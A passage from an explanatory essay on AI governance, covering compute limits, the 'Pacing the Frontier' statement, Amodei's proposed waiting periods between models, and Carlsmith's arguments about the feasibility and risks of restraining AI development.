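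A limit on research compute could slow capabilities much more than alignment. Suppose a company uses 6 units of compute for safety and 94 for capabilities, and a law cuts the total to 50 but lets it keep all 6 for safety, leaving 44 for capabilities. In the model Tadepalli uses, capabilities research would then progress at about 71% of its former speed with the same labor, while safety research would be unaffected. Tadepalli also thinks his analysis favors such limits. But regulators would have to decide which experiments counted as safety, and companies would have a reason to label as much work as possible as safety.

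*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by employees of frontier AI companies, says that companies may be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," but does not call for an immediate slowdown.

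The statement has 1,386 signatories, including chief scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Its wide support is partly because people who disagree about whether to slow down now can still agree to prepare the tools for doing so. It leaves open who would decide to use those tools and when. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, signed but warned that the plan works only if it is international, and that carrying it out badly could make things worse.

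Amodei, who also signed, made a more specific proposal in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He wants a law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and that gives governments a way to pace the most advanced work. The law would also set speed limits, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

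Such a wait would matter more as research accelerated. Suppose four successive models would take eight, four, two and one months to build, for a total of 15 months. Adding a three-month wait for each model would bring the total to 27 months, and the wait would make up three of the four months spent on the last model. The real delay would be shorter, since people and older models could keep working during the wait. Alignment would benefit most if its researchers could use the new model during that time. The January forecaster suggested a similar wait of one month, during which a company would use each new model only for safety research.

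Ninety days might be enough to run hundreds of short experiments like those of Chen and colleagues. It would do little for the long chains of work that Soares describes, unless AI could greatly shorten them. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Mills adds that President Trump has said he will not slow AI down, and that companies need ever better models to justify their enormous investments.

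Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues for what he calls capability restraint, the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) argues that safety takes time even if AI does all the alignment research. Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would already be "building the brakes". An Anthropic report quoted by The Decoder similarly says it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause so that alignment research can keep up.

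Carlsmith gives unusual weight to the difficulties of restraint. Governments can track advanced chips because they come from a few suppliers, but better algorithms are much harder to detect. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result every year, a hidden data center could do eight times as much after three years. An international agreement could also concentrate power in a few hands or give an advantage to authoritarian governments that cheat. Restraint could also create a compute overhang, a buildup of computing power that would allow rapid progress once the restraint ended.

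He thinks it is simpler to stop all progress than to let alignment research continue and approve new models once they are safe enough. Approval would require an international body to evaluate each country's systems, perhaps with access to algorithms the countries want to keep secret. The body would also have to judge whether the alignment research was good enough, and AI systems might have done most of that research by then.
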